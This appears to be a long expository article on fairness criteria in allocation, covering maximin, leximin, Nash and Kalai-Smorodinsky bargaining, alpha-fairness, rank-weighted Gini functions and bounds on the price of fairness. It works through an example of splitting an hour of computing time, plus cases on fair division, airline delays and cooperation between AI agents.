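Suppose one agent has a utility of 1 and 999 others have 100 each. A change would raise the first agent's utility to 1.01 and reduce everyone else's to 2. Both maximin and leximin favour the change. Harsanyi gives a similar example, in which an expensive treatment would slightly help one severely disabled person but prevent many other people from getting a higher education.

Rawls himself raised a similar objection. It seems strange that a billion-dollar gain for the better-off should be allowed or ruled out depending on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replied that such choices don't arise in a society with equal liberties and open opportunities. He later added that maximin applies to the structure of society and not to small-scale decisions, such as which patient a doctor treats. Harsanyi answered that health budgets pose the same problem for hundreds of thousands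 of patients, and he was right that scale makes little difference. Rawls's first reply is more persuasive for societies, but it doesn't help a scheduler that must choose among the options its machines allow.

A different problem is that maximin gives an agent more time the less utility it gets from each minute. If B's utility were (1 − t)/100, maximin would set 4t = (1 − t)/100, so t would be 1/401. A would get about nine seconds of the hour, and each agent would have a utility of about 0.01. But if B got no utility from any amount of time, leximin would switch to giving A the whole hour.

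It sometimes seems fair to give more to an agent that benefits less. Sen proposed in 1973 that someone who would be worse off than another person whenever their incomes were equal, perhaps because of a disability, should receive more income. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) notes that Hammond equity generalises and strengthens this proposal. Comparing resources instead of utilities, as Rawls does, would give A and B half an hour each. This stops B from taking nearly everything, but gives no extra help to an agent whose needs are greater through no fault of its own.

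Harsanyi's best-known medical example is less damaging to maximin than he thought. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says the difference principle would require giving the drug to the cancer patient. But whoever goes without it dies. If immediate death counts as 0 for either patient, recovery as 50 and the extra months as 1, treating the otherwise healthy patient gives (50, 0) and treating the cancer patient gives (0, 1). Maximin ranks these outcomes equally, and leximin favours treating the patient who would recover. Harsanyi's conclusion holds only if the cancer patient would be worse off even if both died, perhaps because of earlier suffering.

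Another common objection to equality is that it can favour levelling down, making some people worse off without helping anyone. An even split of the hour gives (2, ½). Suppose the scheduler could slow A's program until the result was (½, ½). Maximin ranks the two outcomes equally, but leximin ranks (2, ½) higher. Leximin never favours levelling down. If some agents lose and nobody gains, no number in the sorted list rises and at least one falls, so the new outcome ranks lower.

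Some measures of inequality do favour (½, ½). One, an example from Bosmans and Ooghe, ranks outcomes by the gap between the highest and lowest utility. By this measure, (½, ½) beats (2, ½), and so does (0, 0), the result of leaving the machine idle. The Gini index, used alone, also favours (½, ½). Leximin is closer to the attitude of Rawls's choosers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that they are not envious and care about how much they have, not how it compares with what others have.

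### Computing the answer

The minimum has a sharp corner where the worst-off agent changes, which can cause problems for optimisation methods that rely on slopes. A standard trick avoids this by adding a variable z and maximising it while requiring every agent's utility to be at least z. In the hour example, we maximise z subject to z ≤ 4t, z ≤ 1 − t and 0 ≤ t ≤ 1. Adding the first condition to four times the second gives 5z ≤ 4, so z can't exceed 0.8. When the utilities and constraints are linear, this is a linear programme, which standard software can solve even with many thousands of agents. The same trick finds the schedule that minimises the busiest machine's load, provided the machines' owners report their speeds honestly.

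Leximin takes several rounds. We first solve the maximin problem and identify the agents that cannot rise above the minimum without pushing someone else below it. We fix their utilities, maximise the minimum for the rest, and repeat. With A, B and C, the first round gives z = 0.5 and fixes C, and the second gives A and B 0.8 each. There are never more rounds than agents, though each round may involve several linear programmes. Indivisible items complicate this because there may be no obvious agent to fix. For example, if the best feasible outcomes are (1, 2) and (2, 1), either agent could rise above 1, but not both.

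No continuous function can represent leximin, so we cannot replace these rounds with a single continuous formula to maximise. For every positive whole number k, leximin ranks (1 + 1/k, 2) above (1, 9). As k grows, the first outcome approaches (1, 2), so a continuous function would have to score (1, 2) at least as high as (1, 9), but leximin ranks it lower. A tiny measurement error in the lowest utility can therefore reverse the ranking.

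Even a discontinuous function can't represent leximin if utilities can be any real numbers. For every number x, the score of (x, x + 2) would have to be higher than that of (x, x + 1), leaving a gap between them. Gaps for different values of x could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. That is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

A formula for leximin does exist if utilities are whole numbers. With three agents, we can calculate 4 to the power −u for each agent's utility u and minimise the total. Each step down the utility scale multiplies an agent's term by 4, enough to outweigh any gains by the two agents above it. But the terms soon become tiny as utility rises. If the utilities are 1, 50 and 60, ordinary computer arithmetic rounds away the last two terms when it adds them to the first, and the formula gives the same answer as maximin.

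## Multiplying gains: Nash welfare and bargaining

Maximin gives A and B a utility of 0.8 each from the hour of computing time. If A could get a utility of 1 by using its own machine, it would turn this offer down. Bargaining theory accounts for what each agent gets if they don't agree, and its best-known solution multiplies the agents' gains over that result.

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two agents who can benefit from cooperating in more than one way. His model has a set of feasible payoff pairs and a fallback point, the payoffs the agents get if they fail to agree. An outcome is individually rational if neither agent gets less than its fallback payoff. The agents can agree on lotteries over outcomes, so if two payoff pairs are feasible, every point on the line segment between them is too.

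### Nash's axioms

In Nash's paper the third condition below is built into the theory of utility. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, lists it separately, as most later authors do:

1. Efficiency: the agreed outcome is Pareto efficient.
2. Symmetry: if swapping the two agents leaves the feasible set and the fallback point unchanged, both get the same payoff.
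3. Scale invariance: multiplying one agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change which agreement the agents reach.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some outcomes become unavailable but the agreed one remains, and the fallback point is the same, the agreement stands. (Arrow's condition of the same name is about how a group ranks pairs of options.)

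Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four. It picks the individually rational outcome with the largest product of gains, (u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B), where d_A and d_B are the fallback payoffs.

The first three axioms are enough to divide the hour of computing time when the fallback is (0, 0). Dividing A's utility by 4 turns the line of efficient splits into one from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The problem is now symmetric, so each agent gets a utility of ½. Multiplying A's utility by 4 to restore the original scale gives (2, ½), which is an even split of the hour.

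Most feasible sets do not become symmetric when we rescale them, so the argument also needs the fourth axiom, independence. We first rescale the utilities so that the fallback is (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible outcome can now have a sum above 2. If one did, moving slightly from (1, 1) towards it would raise the product above 1, because the product and the sum change at almost the same rate near (1, 1). The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose outer edge is the line where the sum is 2. Efficiency and symmetry select (1, 1) in the larger set. Removing the extra outcomes leaves (1, 1) available, so by independence it is also the solution to the original problem.

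Rescaling one agent's utility multiplies every product of gains by the same number without changing their order, and adding a constant to it doesn't change the gains. Nash's rule therefore doesn't require comparing utilities between agents.

Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who own nine items between them and have no money. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so letting Bill keep it would raise the total gain from 17 to 18. But the gains would then be 14 and 4, and their product only 56.

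*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) showed that the efficiency axiom is stronger than necessary, since replacing it with individual rationality gives the same solution.

### Rewarding a strong fallback

Now suppose A can secure a utility of 1 on its own, so the fallback is (1, 0). The product of gains is (4t − 1)(1 − t), which is largest at t = 0.625. A's utility is then 2.5 and B's is 0.375. A's fallback is worth as much to it as 15 minutes of the shared machine. The rule gives A those 15 minutes and splits the other 45 equally, so A ends up with 37½ minutes.

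A would have accepted the even split too, since 2 is more than 1. Individual rationality requires only that A get at least 15 minutes. The extra 7½ minutes that A gains from its fallback are a reward for bargaining strength, and it is hard to see why A deserves them.

Threats make the objection stronger. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to agents who can choose what will happen if talks fail. Suppose each agent has a spare machine worth 15 minutes of the shared one. The fallback is then (1, ¼), and the hour is again split evenly. A now threatens to jam B's spare machine if they don't agree, although A would also lose half the value of its own. If B believes the threat, the fallback becomes (½, 0) and A's share rises to almost 34 minutes. In this example, any credible threat increases A's share if carrying it out would take more minutes from B than from A.

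How serious this is depends on how the solution is used. Kıbrıs distinguishes between predicting what bargainers will agree on and advising an arbitrator. A prediction should reflect threats if real bargainers respond to them. An arbitrator has less reason to reward threats and can often choose a different benchmark, such as no computing time for either agent, or the farmers' legal rights in the earlier water-sharing example.

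The prediction has some theoretical support. In a game that Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, two agents take turns proposing a split, and each rejection delays agreement. Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of any share by 10%. If the proposer can secure a share x, the other agent will accept 0.9x, the value of waiting to propose next. So x = 1 − 0.9x, and the first proposer gets about 53%. As the loss from delay shrinks, the split approaches one half each. Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky proved in 1986 that such games lead to Nash's solution more generally. Experiments with people have not consistently supported Nash's solution or its rivals.

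The solution also favours agents who are willing to take risks. If B is more cautious and its utility is √(1 − t), the product 4t√(1 − t) is largest at t = ⅔, so B's share falls from 30 minutes to 20, even though B still wants as much time as possible and only its attitude to gambles has changed. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) warns that such distortions can heavily favour one agent when the utilities come from a neural network that stands in for a person. In the paper's method, a mediator asks each agent only which way it would most like to move the current proposal.

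Using only the agents' rankings would avoid the problem. But Kıbrıs reports that Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that, with two agents and infinitely many options, the only rules left always favour the same agent or always choose the fallback.

### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

Suppose A has only half an hour of work to run, so its utility can't exceed 2. The cap removes outcomes such as (4, 0) but leaves (2, ½), so Nash's solution stays the same. One might reasonably object that only B has to compromise, since A gets everything it can use while B gets half of what it could.

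Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed giving each agent the same fraction of its maximum gain, with that fraction as large as possible. An agent's maximum gain is the most it could gain without pushing the other below its fallback. Without the cap, the maximum gains are 4 and 1, and the solution is (2, ½), the same as Nash's. With the cap, the maximum gains are 2 and 1, and the solution is (4/3, 2/3). Each agent gets two thirds of its maximum, and A has 20 minutes.

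Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution keeps Nash's first three axioms but replaces independence with monotonicity, which requires that an agent not end up worse off when the feasible set grows and the other agent's maximum stays the same. Nash's solution can violate this. Suppose A gets a utility of 3 from its first 15 minutes and only 1 more from the remaining 45. The product is largest when A has 15 minutes, which gives (3, 0.75). A new chip then lets A's utility rise steadily to 4 over the first 18 minutes. Every split is at least as good for both agents as before, and their maximum payoffs haven't changed. Nash's solution now gives A 18 minutes, and B's utility falls to 0.7. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution also starts at (3, 0.75), but it moves to about (3.08, 0.77) with the new chip, so both agents gain.

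This is a good reason to prefer their solution when agents have to agree to improvements, since B would veto the chip under Nash's. Independence also has practical advantages. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, lifting A's cap moves A from 20 minutes to 30, even though A never gets any of the newly available outcomes. An agent can therefore gain from outcomes that nobody intends to choose, and the designer has to find out each agent's true best case.

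Nash's solution is also easier to extend to larger groups. Suppose a third agent, C, earns a fee of up to 1 in proportion to how long the machine is busy, whoever is using it. A and B can each get at most half of their maximum if we treat them alike, so giving all three agents the same fraction of their maximum would yield (2, ½, ½). But C could get 1 without reducing what A or B gets. Roth proved in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* that with three or more agents, no efficient solution has all the other properties that Kalai and Smorodinsky required. Imai (1983) modified their solution in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* by applying the idea behind leximin. In this example, the modified solution would raise C to 1 once A and B can rise no further.

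### Logarithms and proportional fairness

Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, maximising Nash welfare is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the agents' gains. Equal percentage increases therefore count equally. Raising one agent's gain from 1 to 2 adds as much to this sum as raising another's from 10 to 20.

At the maximum, moving to any other feasible outcome changes the agents' gains by percentages that add up to zero or less. Network engineers call this property proportional fairness. For example, starting from the even split of the hour, giving A six more minutes raises its utility by 20% and lowers B's by 20%. The maximin split, where A has 12 minutes, lacks this property, because moving to an even split raises A's utility by 150% and lowers B's by only 37.5%.

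To see why the property holds, suppose the percentages for some other outcome added up to more than zero. A small step towards that outcome would raise the sum of the logarithms, so the starting point would not be the maximum. This argument requires the small step to be feasible, which lotteries or divisible goods guarantee.

Divisible goods can also be allocated through a market in which every agent has the same budget and prices are set so that the agents together buy exactly the available supply. If each agent's utility is proportional to the amount it gets of each good, the resulting allocations are the ones that maximise Nash welfare. With a budget of $1 each and a price of $2 for the hour, A and B each buy half. No agent envies another, because each could have afforded the other's purchases.

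### Goods that cannot be split

Envy is sometimes unavoidable with indivisible goods, as when two agents want the same painting. A weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one good, allows one agent to envy another only if removing some single good from the other's bundle would end the envy.

Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, proved that maximising the product always meets this standard and is Pareto efficient, provided that values are additive. This means that a bundle is worth the sum of what its goods are worth separately. To compare the product with the sum and the minimum, suppose the scheduler must divide the hour into four slots of 15 minutes:

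| Slots for A and B | Utilities | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 4, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 3, ¼ | 3.25 | ¼ | 0.75 |
| 2 and 2 | 2, ½ | 2.5 | ½ | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1, ¾ | 1.75 | ¾ | 0.75 |
| 0 and 4 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Maximizing the sum gives A all four slots, and B would still envy A if we removed one of them. Maximin gives B three slots, and A would still envy B if we removed one and left B with two. Maximizing the product gives each agent two slots.

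The proof shows that if A would envy B whichever single good we removed from B's bundle, then moving one good from B to A raises the product. Choose the good in B's bundle with the lowest ratio of B's value to A's value. This ratio is no higher than the same ratio for the whole bundle. Even with this good added, A's bundle is worth less to A than B's original bundle. The good is therefore a smaller fraction of B's old utility than of A's new utility, so moving it raises the product. In the maximin allocation, for example, a slot is one third of B's utility but would be half of A's new utility, and moving it raises the product from 0.75 to 1.

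Letting agents take turns picking their favourite remaining good also meets the standard, but the result may be inefficient, since an agent might prefer to swap one good for several others.

The fair-division website Spliddit adopted Nash welfare in May 2016, after one of four brothers dividing more than 30 pieces of furniture wrote to complain about its previous method. He had tested the old method with three people who valued five goods equally, and it gave one person three goods and the others one each. Nash welfare gives two people two goods each and the third person one. Finding the allocation that maximizes Nash welfare is NP-hard, but Caragiannis and colleagues wrote an algorithm that handled 50 people and 150 goods in under 30 seconds.

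They also tested a different standard, the maximin share, on 1,281 real cases from the site. An agent's maximin share is the most value it could guarantee itself if it divided the goods into one bundle per agent and then received the bundle it liked least. Maximizing Nash welfare gave every agent its full share in more than 95% of cases and at least three quarters of it in the rest. In theory, with three agents, it guarantees only half of the share.

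Other welfare functions fail even a much looser standard. Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, allowed the removal of any fixed number of goods, such as ten or a hundred. Among rules that maximise a continuous, strictly increasing function of utilities, only those equivalent to Nash welfare always meet the standard when everyone can get a positive utility. The proof uses many identical goods. Every agent must then get almost the same number of them, however much it values each one, and only the product is unaffected by those differences in scale.

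A stricter standard requires envy to disappear whichever good we remove. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX*, proved that maximizing Nash welfare meets this standard if goods have at most two possible values, but not always if they have three or more. Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), in *EFX Need Not Exist*, found a case with three agents and eight goods in which no allocation meets it. The goods in their example partly duplicate one another. For additive values, we still don't know whether such an allocation always exists with four or more agents.

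A second hammer is usually worth less than the first, so values are often not additive. *When One Good Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that with such diminishing returns, sometimes no efficient allocation meets even the weaker standard of envy-freeness up to one good. Additivity is therefore an important assumption, though a convenient one for a website that asks people to spread 1,000 points over a list of goods.

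### Zero and negative utilities

If any agent gains nothing, the product is zero whatever the others get. With three agents and two indivisible goods, every allocation scores zero, including throwing both goods away. Caragiannis and colleagues solve this by first finding the largest group of agents who can all have positive utility, then maximising the product for that group. If several groups are equally large, the choice among them is arbitrary, and the agents left out get nothing.

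Negative numbers are worse because losses of 3 each give a product of 9, which beats gains of 2 each, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Nash's solution avoids this by considering only outcomes in which nobody falls below the fallback. If there are none, for example because the agents have to share an unavoidable loss, it gives no answer. Adding a constant to make all the numbers positive changes the result unless the fallback moves with it. In the earlier example, adding 1 to B's utility alone moves the whole hour to A.

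Small changes to very small gains can also have a large effect on the product. Raising one agent's gain from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles the product, enough to offset cutting another agent's gain from 4 to 2. The rule is therefore risky when small gains are measured inaccurately.

### When agents follow different welfare functions

The sum, the minimum and the product all have serious arguments behind them, so people who deploy agents separately may choose different ones. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied what happens when such agents meet. Their simplest game has two players who each choose a Bach or a Stravinsky concert:

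| | Second chooses Bach | Second chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The sum of payoffs is highest if both players go to Bach, and the minimum is highest if both go to Stravinsky. The product is highest if they choose the concert by tossing a coin that both can see, which gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. If the first player chooses by the sum and the second by the minimum, they go to different concerts and get nothing, though both would have preferred going to either concert together.

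The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning in repeated versions of this game, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in two games where players collect coins on a grid. One of their methods trains an agent to maximise a chosen welfare function and to punish a partner that seems to defect. They then paired agents that had trained separately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary coin game, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated. In the two games with several efficient outcomes, they did somewhat worse even when they shared a welfare function, and much worse when their welfare functions differed.

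The more complex of these games has a coin that both players must collect together and another that only one of them can take. Always collecting the shared coin gives the highest total but benefits one player more. An agent that dislikes inequality therefore wants the disadvantaged player to take some of the other coins. The table shows how well pairs cooperated, on a scale where 0 means failure and 1 means the best possible result under one of the two welfare functions:

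| First agent's welfare function | Second uses the sum | Second penalises inequality | Second accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Sum with a penalty for inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score is 0.12 partly because an agent following one welfare function can mistake its partner's attempt to follow another for defection and punish it. But swapping the two welfare functions raises the score to 0.92, so disagreement does not always cause failure. This is probably because the advantaged player is then willing to share more than its partner asks for.

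Flexible agents accept either welfare function and switch at random when they notice that their partner is following the other one. This raises the score from 0.12 to 0.69 if only the second agent is flexible, and to 0.91 if only the first is. But a flexible agent ends up following a stubborn partner's welfare function. Each owner therefore has a reason to deploy a stubborn agent, and two stubborn agents can fail to agree. The experiments used small games, and the agents knew each other's rewards. In practice, agents would also have to work out whether a partner has a different idea of fairness or is just selfish.

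Later research has not solved the problem. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) uses Nash's solution as the standard for AI negotiators and reports that common generative models achieve almost none of the possible joint gains on records of human negotiations. A shared standard would help, but owners whose agents would do better under another rule have a reason to reject it.

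*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies what agents can guarantee themselves without a shared standard, if they can read each other's programs and renegotiate when their first choices clash. Under certain assumptions about their beliefs, each agent can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, but renegotiation cannot guarantee more. In the concert game, this would give the players at least 2 and 1 instead of nothing. For the hour of computing time, each agent is guaranteed only 0, because one efficient split leaves A with 0 and another leaves B with 0.

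## Families between the sum and the minimum, and the price of fairness

Maximizing the sum of utilities gives A the whole hour of computing time, maximizing the product gives A 30 minutes, and maximin gives A only 12. A designer who wants to protect B but thinks maximin sacrifices too much total utility can use a family of welfare functions that moves from the sum to the minimum as a parameter is adjusted. The same family lets a designer see how much total utility is lost with each step towards equality.

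### Alpha-fairness

The best-known family is alpha-fairness. It transforms each agent's utility, which must be positive, and adds up the results:

W(u) = the sum of uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α), if α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

W(u) = the sum of log uᵢ, if α = 1

When α is 0, this is the plain sum, and when α is ½, it gives the same ranking as adding square roots. The first formula would divide by zero at α = 1, so we use the logarithm there. Subtracting 1/(1−α) from every term doesn't change the ranking, and each term then approaches log uᵢ as α approaches 1. Adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying utilities, so α = 1 is Nash welfare.

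*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) explains α as an exchange rate. If agent j is better off than agent i, a gain of one small unit for i makes up for a loss of (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α units for j. If j has ten times as much utility as i, the acceptable loss is 1 unit when α is 0, about 3 when it is ½, 10 when it is 1 and 100 when it is 2. The acceptable loss grows without limit as α increases, which is why the family approaches maximin.

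In the hour example, A loses 4 units for each unit that B gains. The designer should therefore keep moving time from A to B until (u_A/u_B)^α falls to 4. A then has 4^(1/α) times B's utility, which is 16 times if α is ½, 4 times if α is 1 and twice if α is 2.

The table gives the resulting splits and two measures of what each one gives up. The price of fairness is the share of the largest possible total that the designer gives up. The price of efficiency is the share of the best possible minimum that the worst-off agent loses. Here the largest total is 4 and the best minimum is 0.8.

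| α | A's minutes | Utilities of A and B | Total | Price of fairness | Price of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 60 | 4, 0 | 4 | 0% | 100% |
| ½ | 48 | 3.2, 0.2 | 3.4 | 15% | 75% |
| 1 (product) | 30 | 2, 0.5 | 2.5 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 20 | 4/3, 2/3 | 2 | 50% | 16.7% |
| ∞ (maximin) | 12 | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.6 | 60% | 0% |

Multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number never changes an alpha-fair ranking, but adding the same number to everyone's can. With α = 1, which ranks outcomes by the product of utilities, (1, 4) and (2, 2) tie. Adding 1 to every utility gives (2, 5) and (3, 3), and the first is now better because its product is 10 against 9. Alpha-fairness therefore requires utilities with a meaningful zero, except at the two ends of the family, the sum and the minimum.

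### Inequality aversion and the priority view

The economist Anthony Atkinson used the same formula in 1970 to measure inequality. He adapted it from work by Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt on risk aversion, with α now measuring aversion to inequality. His method finds the level that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual distribution. For (2, ½), that level is 1 if α is 1, and 0.8 if α is 2. The average utility is 1.25, so a designer with α = 2 would give up 36% of it to remove the inequality. This designer is also indifferent between the even split of the hour and the maximin split, and prefers the 20-minute split to both.

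In ethics, alpha-fairness with a positive α is one version of prioritarianism, which Derek Parfit called the priority view. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Prioritarians don't object to inequality as such. Each agent's utility has its own term in the formula, so the value of helping B depends on how badly off B is, not on A's position.

Chen and Hooker use this distinction to criticise measures of equality, which can treat a transfer between millionaires like a transfer to someone very poor. For example, moving one unit from an agent with 102 to an agent with 100 closes a gap of 2, as does moving one from an agent with 3 to an agent with 1. With α = 1, the second transfer raises welfare almost 3,000 times as much as the first.

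### Weights by rank

The generalised Gini function, which John Weymark introduced in 1981, sorts the utilities from lowest to highest, multiplies them by weights that decrease along the list, and adds the results. Equal weights would give the average, and putting all the weight on the lowest utility would give maximin. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) use the generalised Gini function to train fair agents because it satisfies Pareto efficiency, anonymity and the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle.

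To compare Gini weights with alpha-fairness, suppose A, B and C have utilities of 1, 2 and 10. Weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, from worst off to best off, make the score equal to the average utility multiplied by 1 minus the Gini index. A small gain for A then offsets a loss to C five times as large. Under alpha-fairness with α = 1, it offsets a loss ten times as large. If C's utility rises to 1,000, the ratio stays at 5 under the Gini weights because C's rank hasn't changed, but it rises to 1,000 under alpha-fairness.

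The rank weights also let bystanders affect a dispute. Suppose B and C disagree about something that doesn't affect A. If A has 1, B is in the middle, and a gain for B offsets a loss to C three times as large. If A has 5, B is the worst-off agent, and the gain offsets a loss five times as large. The generalised Gini function therefore violates separability, as maximin does. With α = 1, a gain for B offsets a loss to C five times as large in both cases.

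Because the exchange rate stays constant until two agents swap ranks, maximising the generalised Gini function tends to produce extreme allocations when the feasible set has straight edges. With two agents, the function is equivalent to the earlier mix of the mean and the minimum, which gives A either the whole hour or 12 minutes. The weights that match the Gini index for two agents, ¾ and ¼, still give A the whole hour. One advantage over alpha-fairness is that adding the same constant to everyone's utility leaves the ranking unchanged.

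### Thresholds

Another family sets its parameter in units of utility. John Hooker and H. Paul Williams proposed a function of this kind in 2012, with a threshold Δ. For two agents, the score is the sum of utilities if the gap between them is at least Δ. If the gap is smaller, it is twice the lower utility plus Δ. The added Δ makes the two formulas agree when the gap is exactly Δ. When Δ is 0, the function gives the sum, and when Δ is large enough, it gives maximin.

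For the hour, (4, 0) scores 4 if Δ is no more than 4, while (0.8, 0.8) scores 1.6 + Δ. The maximin split therefore scores higher when Δ exceeds 2.4, the total utility lost by moving to equality. This makes Δ easier to discuss than α. A hospital board might have views on how many total years of life it would give up to treat two groups of patients equally, but probably not on whether α should be 1 or 2.

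Hooker and Williams's function gives the worse-off agent special priority only when the gap is below Δ. An agent who is further behind needs help more, but equality may require too great a sacrifice when the gap is wide. Chen and Hooker want to give priority to those in greatest need, "but not at unlimited cost". Their example is repair crews after a storm, who can restore power to the most households by starting with the cities, but might then leave rural customers without power for a very long time.

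With more than two agents, the 2012 function counts everyone within Δ of the lowest utility as if they had that utility. If Δ is 5, (1, 5, 5) ties with (1, 1, 1). Chen and Hooker's method avoids this by combining the sum with leximin instead of maximin. It maximises several functions in turn, so the utilities of all the disadvantaged agents matter. In tests on allocating health care and placing emergency shelters, it took at most 18 seconds for each value of Δ.

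### How high the price can go

The price of fairness in the hour example depends on the particular utilities of A and B. Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis, who coined the term in 2011, looked for limits that hold much more widely. They assumed that all n agents have the same maximum utility, meaning the most each could get if the designer ignored the others. They also assumed that the feasible set is convex, so that any mixture of two feasible outcomes is feasible too. The price of fairness is then at most:

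- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for the product
- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for maximin

| Number of agents | Product | Maximin |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| **4** | 25% | 36% |
| **100** | 81% | 96.1% |

A communication network shows how the loss can become so large. Suppose ten links in a row each have a capacity of 1. Ten users each need a different link, and 90 users need to send data across all ten. Any of the 100 could reach a rate of 1 if the others sent nothing. The sum of the rates is highest when the ten short-distance users get all the capacity, for a total of 10. Maximising the product of the rates gives each short-distance user 0.1 and each long-distance user 0.01. The total is then 1.9, a loss of 81%. The loss is this large because each long-distance user takes capacity from all ten links.

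*On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) extended the limits to every value of α and added limits on the price of efficiency. A higher α raises the worst-case loss in the total and lowers that of the worst-off agent. The worst-off agent's loss can also be severe in large groups. With 100 agents and α = 1, the paper's formula allows that agent to end up with only 2% of what maximin would guarantee.

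Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, showed that the 2011 limit for the product is exact only when n is a perfect square, because its worst case needs √n favoured agents, which must be a whole number. For two agents, the true maximum is (2 − √3)/4, or 6.7%, instead of the 8.6% given by the 2011 limit. It occurs when maximising the sum gives utilities of about (1, 0.27) and maximising the product gives about (0.68, 0.5).

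### Why fairness costs so much in the hour example

In the hour example, the product loses 37.5% of the total, far more than 6.7%, because the agents' maximum utilities are unequal, at 4 for A and 1 for B. Cao and colleagues also proved that for two agents, when the larger maximum L₁ is at least 1.62 times the smaller maximum L₂, the largest possible loss under the product is half of 1 − L₂/L₁. With maximums of 4 and 1, this is 37.5%, so the hour example is a worst case.

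For two agents, the limit on the loss approaches 50% as the ratio between their maximums grows. For n agents, the loss never exceeds 1 − 1/n of the total, because maximizing the product gives every agent at least 1/n of its maximum when the feasible set is convex, and no outcome can give the group more than the sum of those maximums. Maximin has no such limit. In the earlier variant where B's utility was (1 − t)/100, it lost 99.5% of the total with only two agents.

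The hour example is also close to the worst case for the rest of the alpha-fair family. For two agents whose maximums differ by a factor of 4, the formula from Bertsimas and colleagues caps the loss at 15% when α is ½, 50% when α is 2 and 60.5% for maximin. The losses in the example are 15%, 50% and 60%.

With diminishing returns, fairness reduces the total by less. If the utilities are √(4t) and √(1 − t), maximizing the sum already gives B 12 minutes. Compared with that allocation, the even split lowers the total by only 5%, and maximin lowers it by 20%.

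### Losses in practice

Bertsimas and colleagues tested their ideas on air traffic during bad weather, using data for four airlines with around 4,000 flights a day. They measured an airline's utility as the minutes of delay it saved compared with the existing system, which serves flights in the order of the original schedule.

On one day in May 2005, maximising the sum would have saved 4,230 minutes, but one airline would have saved nothing and another 2,250. Maximin would have saved each of the four airlines 967.5 minutes, for a total of 3,870, a loss of 8.5%. On the other day studied, the loss was 5.6%. Both losses are far below the 36% limit for four equal agents.

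Counting passengers' delays instead of flights' delays made the losses much larger. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the others, so each minute saved on their flights produced more utility. Maximizing the sum favoured those two so heavily that the others saved nothing, and the price of maximin rose to 31% on the first day and 27% on the second. The limit on this price, given the airlines' unequal maximum utilities, is about 53%. The weather and the airports had not changed, so a designer who reports a low price of fairness should also say how they measured utility.

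Medical applications suggest that the worst cases can be a poor guide to practice. Cao and colleagues cite a 2014 finding by John Dickerson and colleagues that the price of fairness is small in the standard model of kidney exchange, where patients with incompatible donors swap them. They also cite a study of US heart transplants in which the product had a lower price of fairness than maximin, as in the hour example.

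The assumptions behind the limits can fail for electricity. Li, Motoki and Zhang (2024), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations*, studied a company that buys power for a group of users. A user's surplus is the value of the power minus what the user pays. The price rises with the total amount the group buys, so one user's consumption raises everyone else's bill. The company therefore has to decide how much to buy as well as how to divide it. Li and colleagues show that the set of possible surpluses need not be convex, even with two users and simple utility functions. When it isn't convex, the limits don't apply unless the company can use lotteries to allocate power and measures each user's outcome by expected surplus.

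### Choosing alpha

A common objection to alpha-fairness is that nobody knows which α to use. Chen and Hooker complain that α has no clear meaning apart from its role in the formula.

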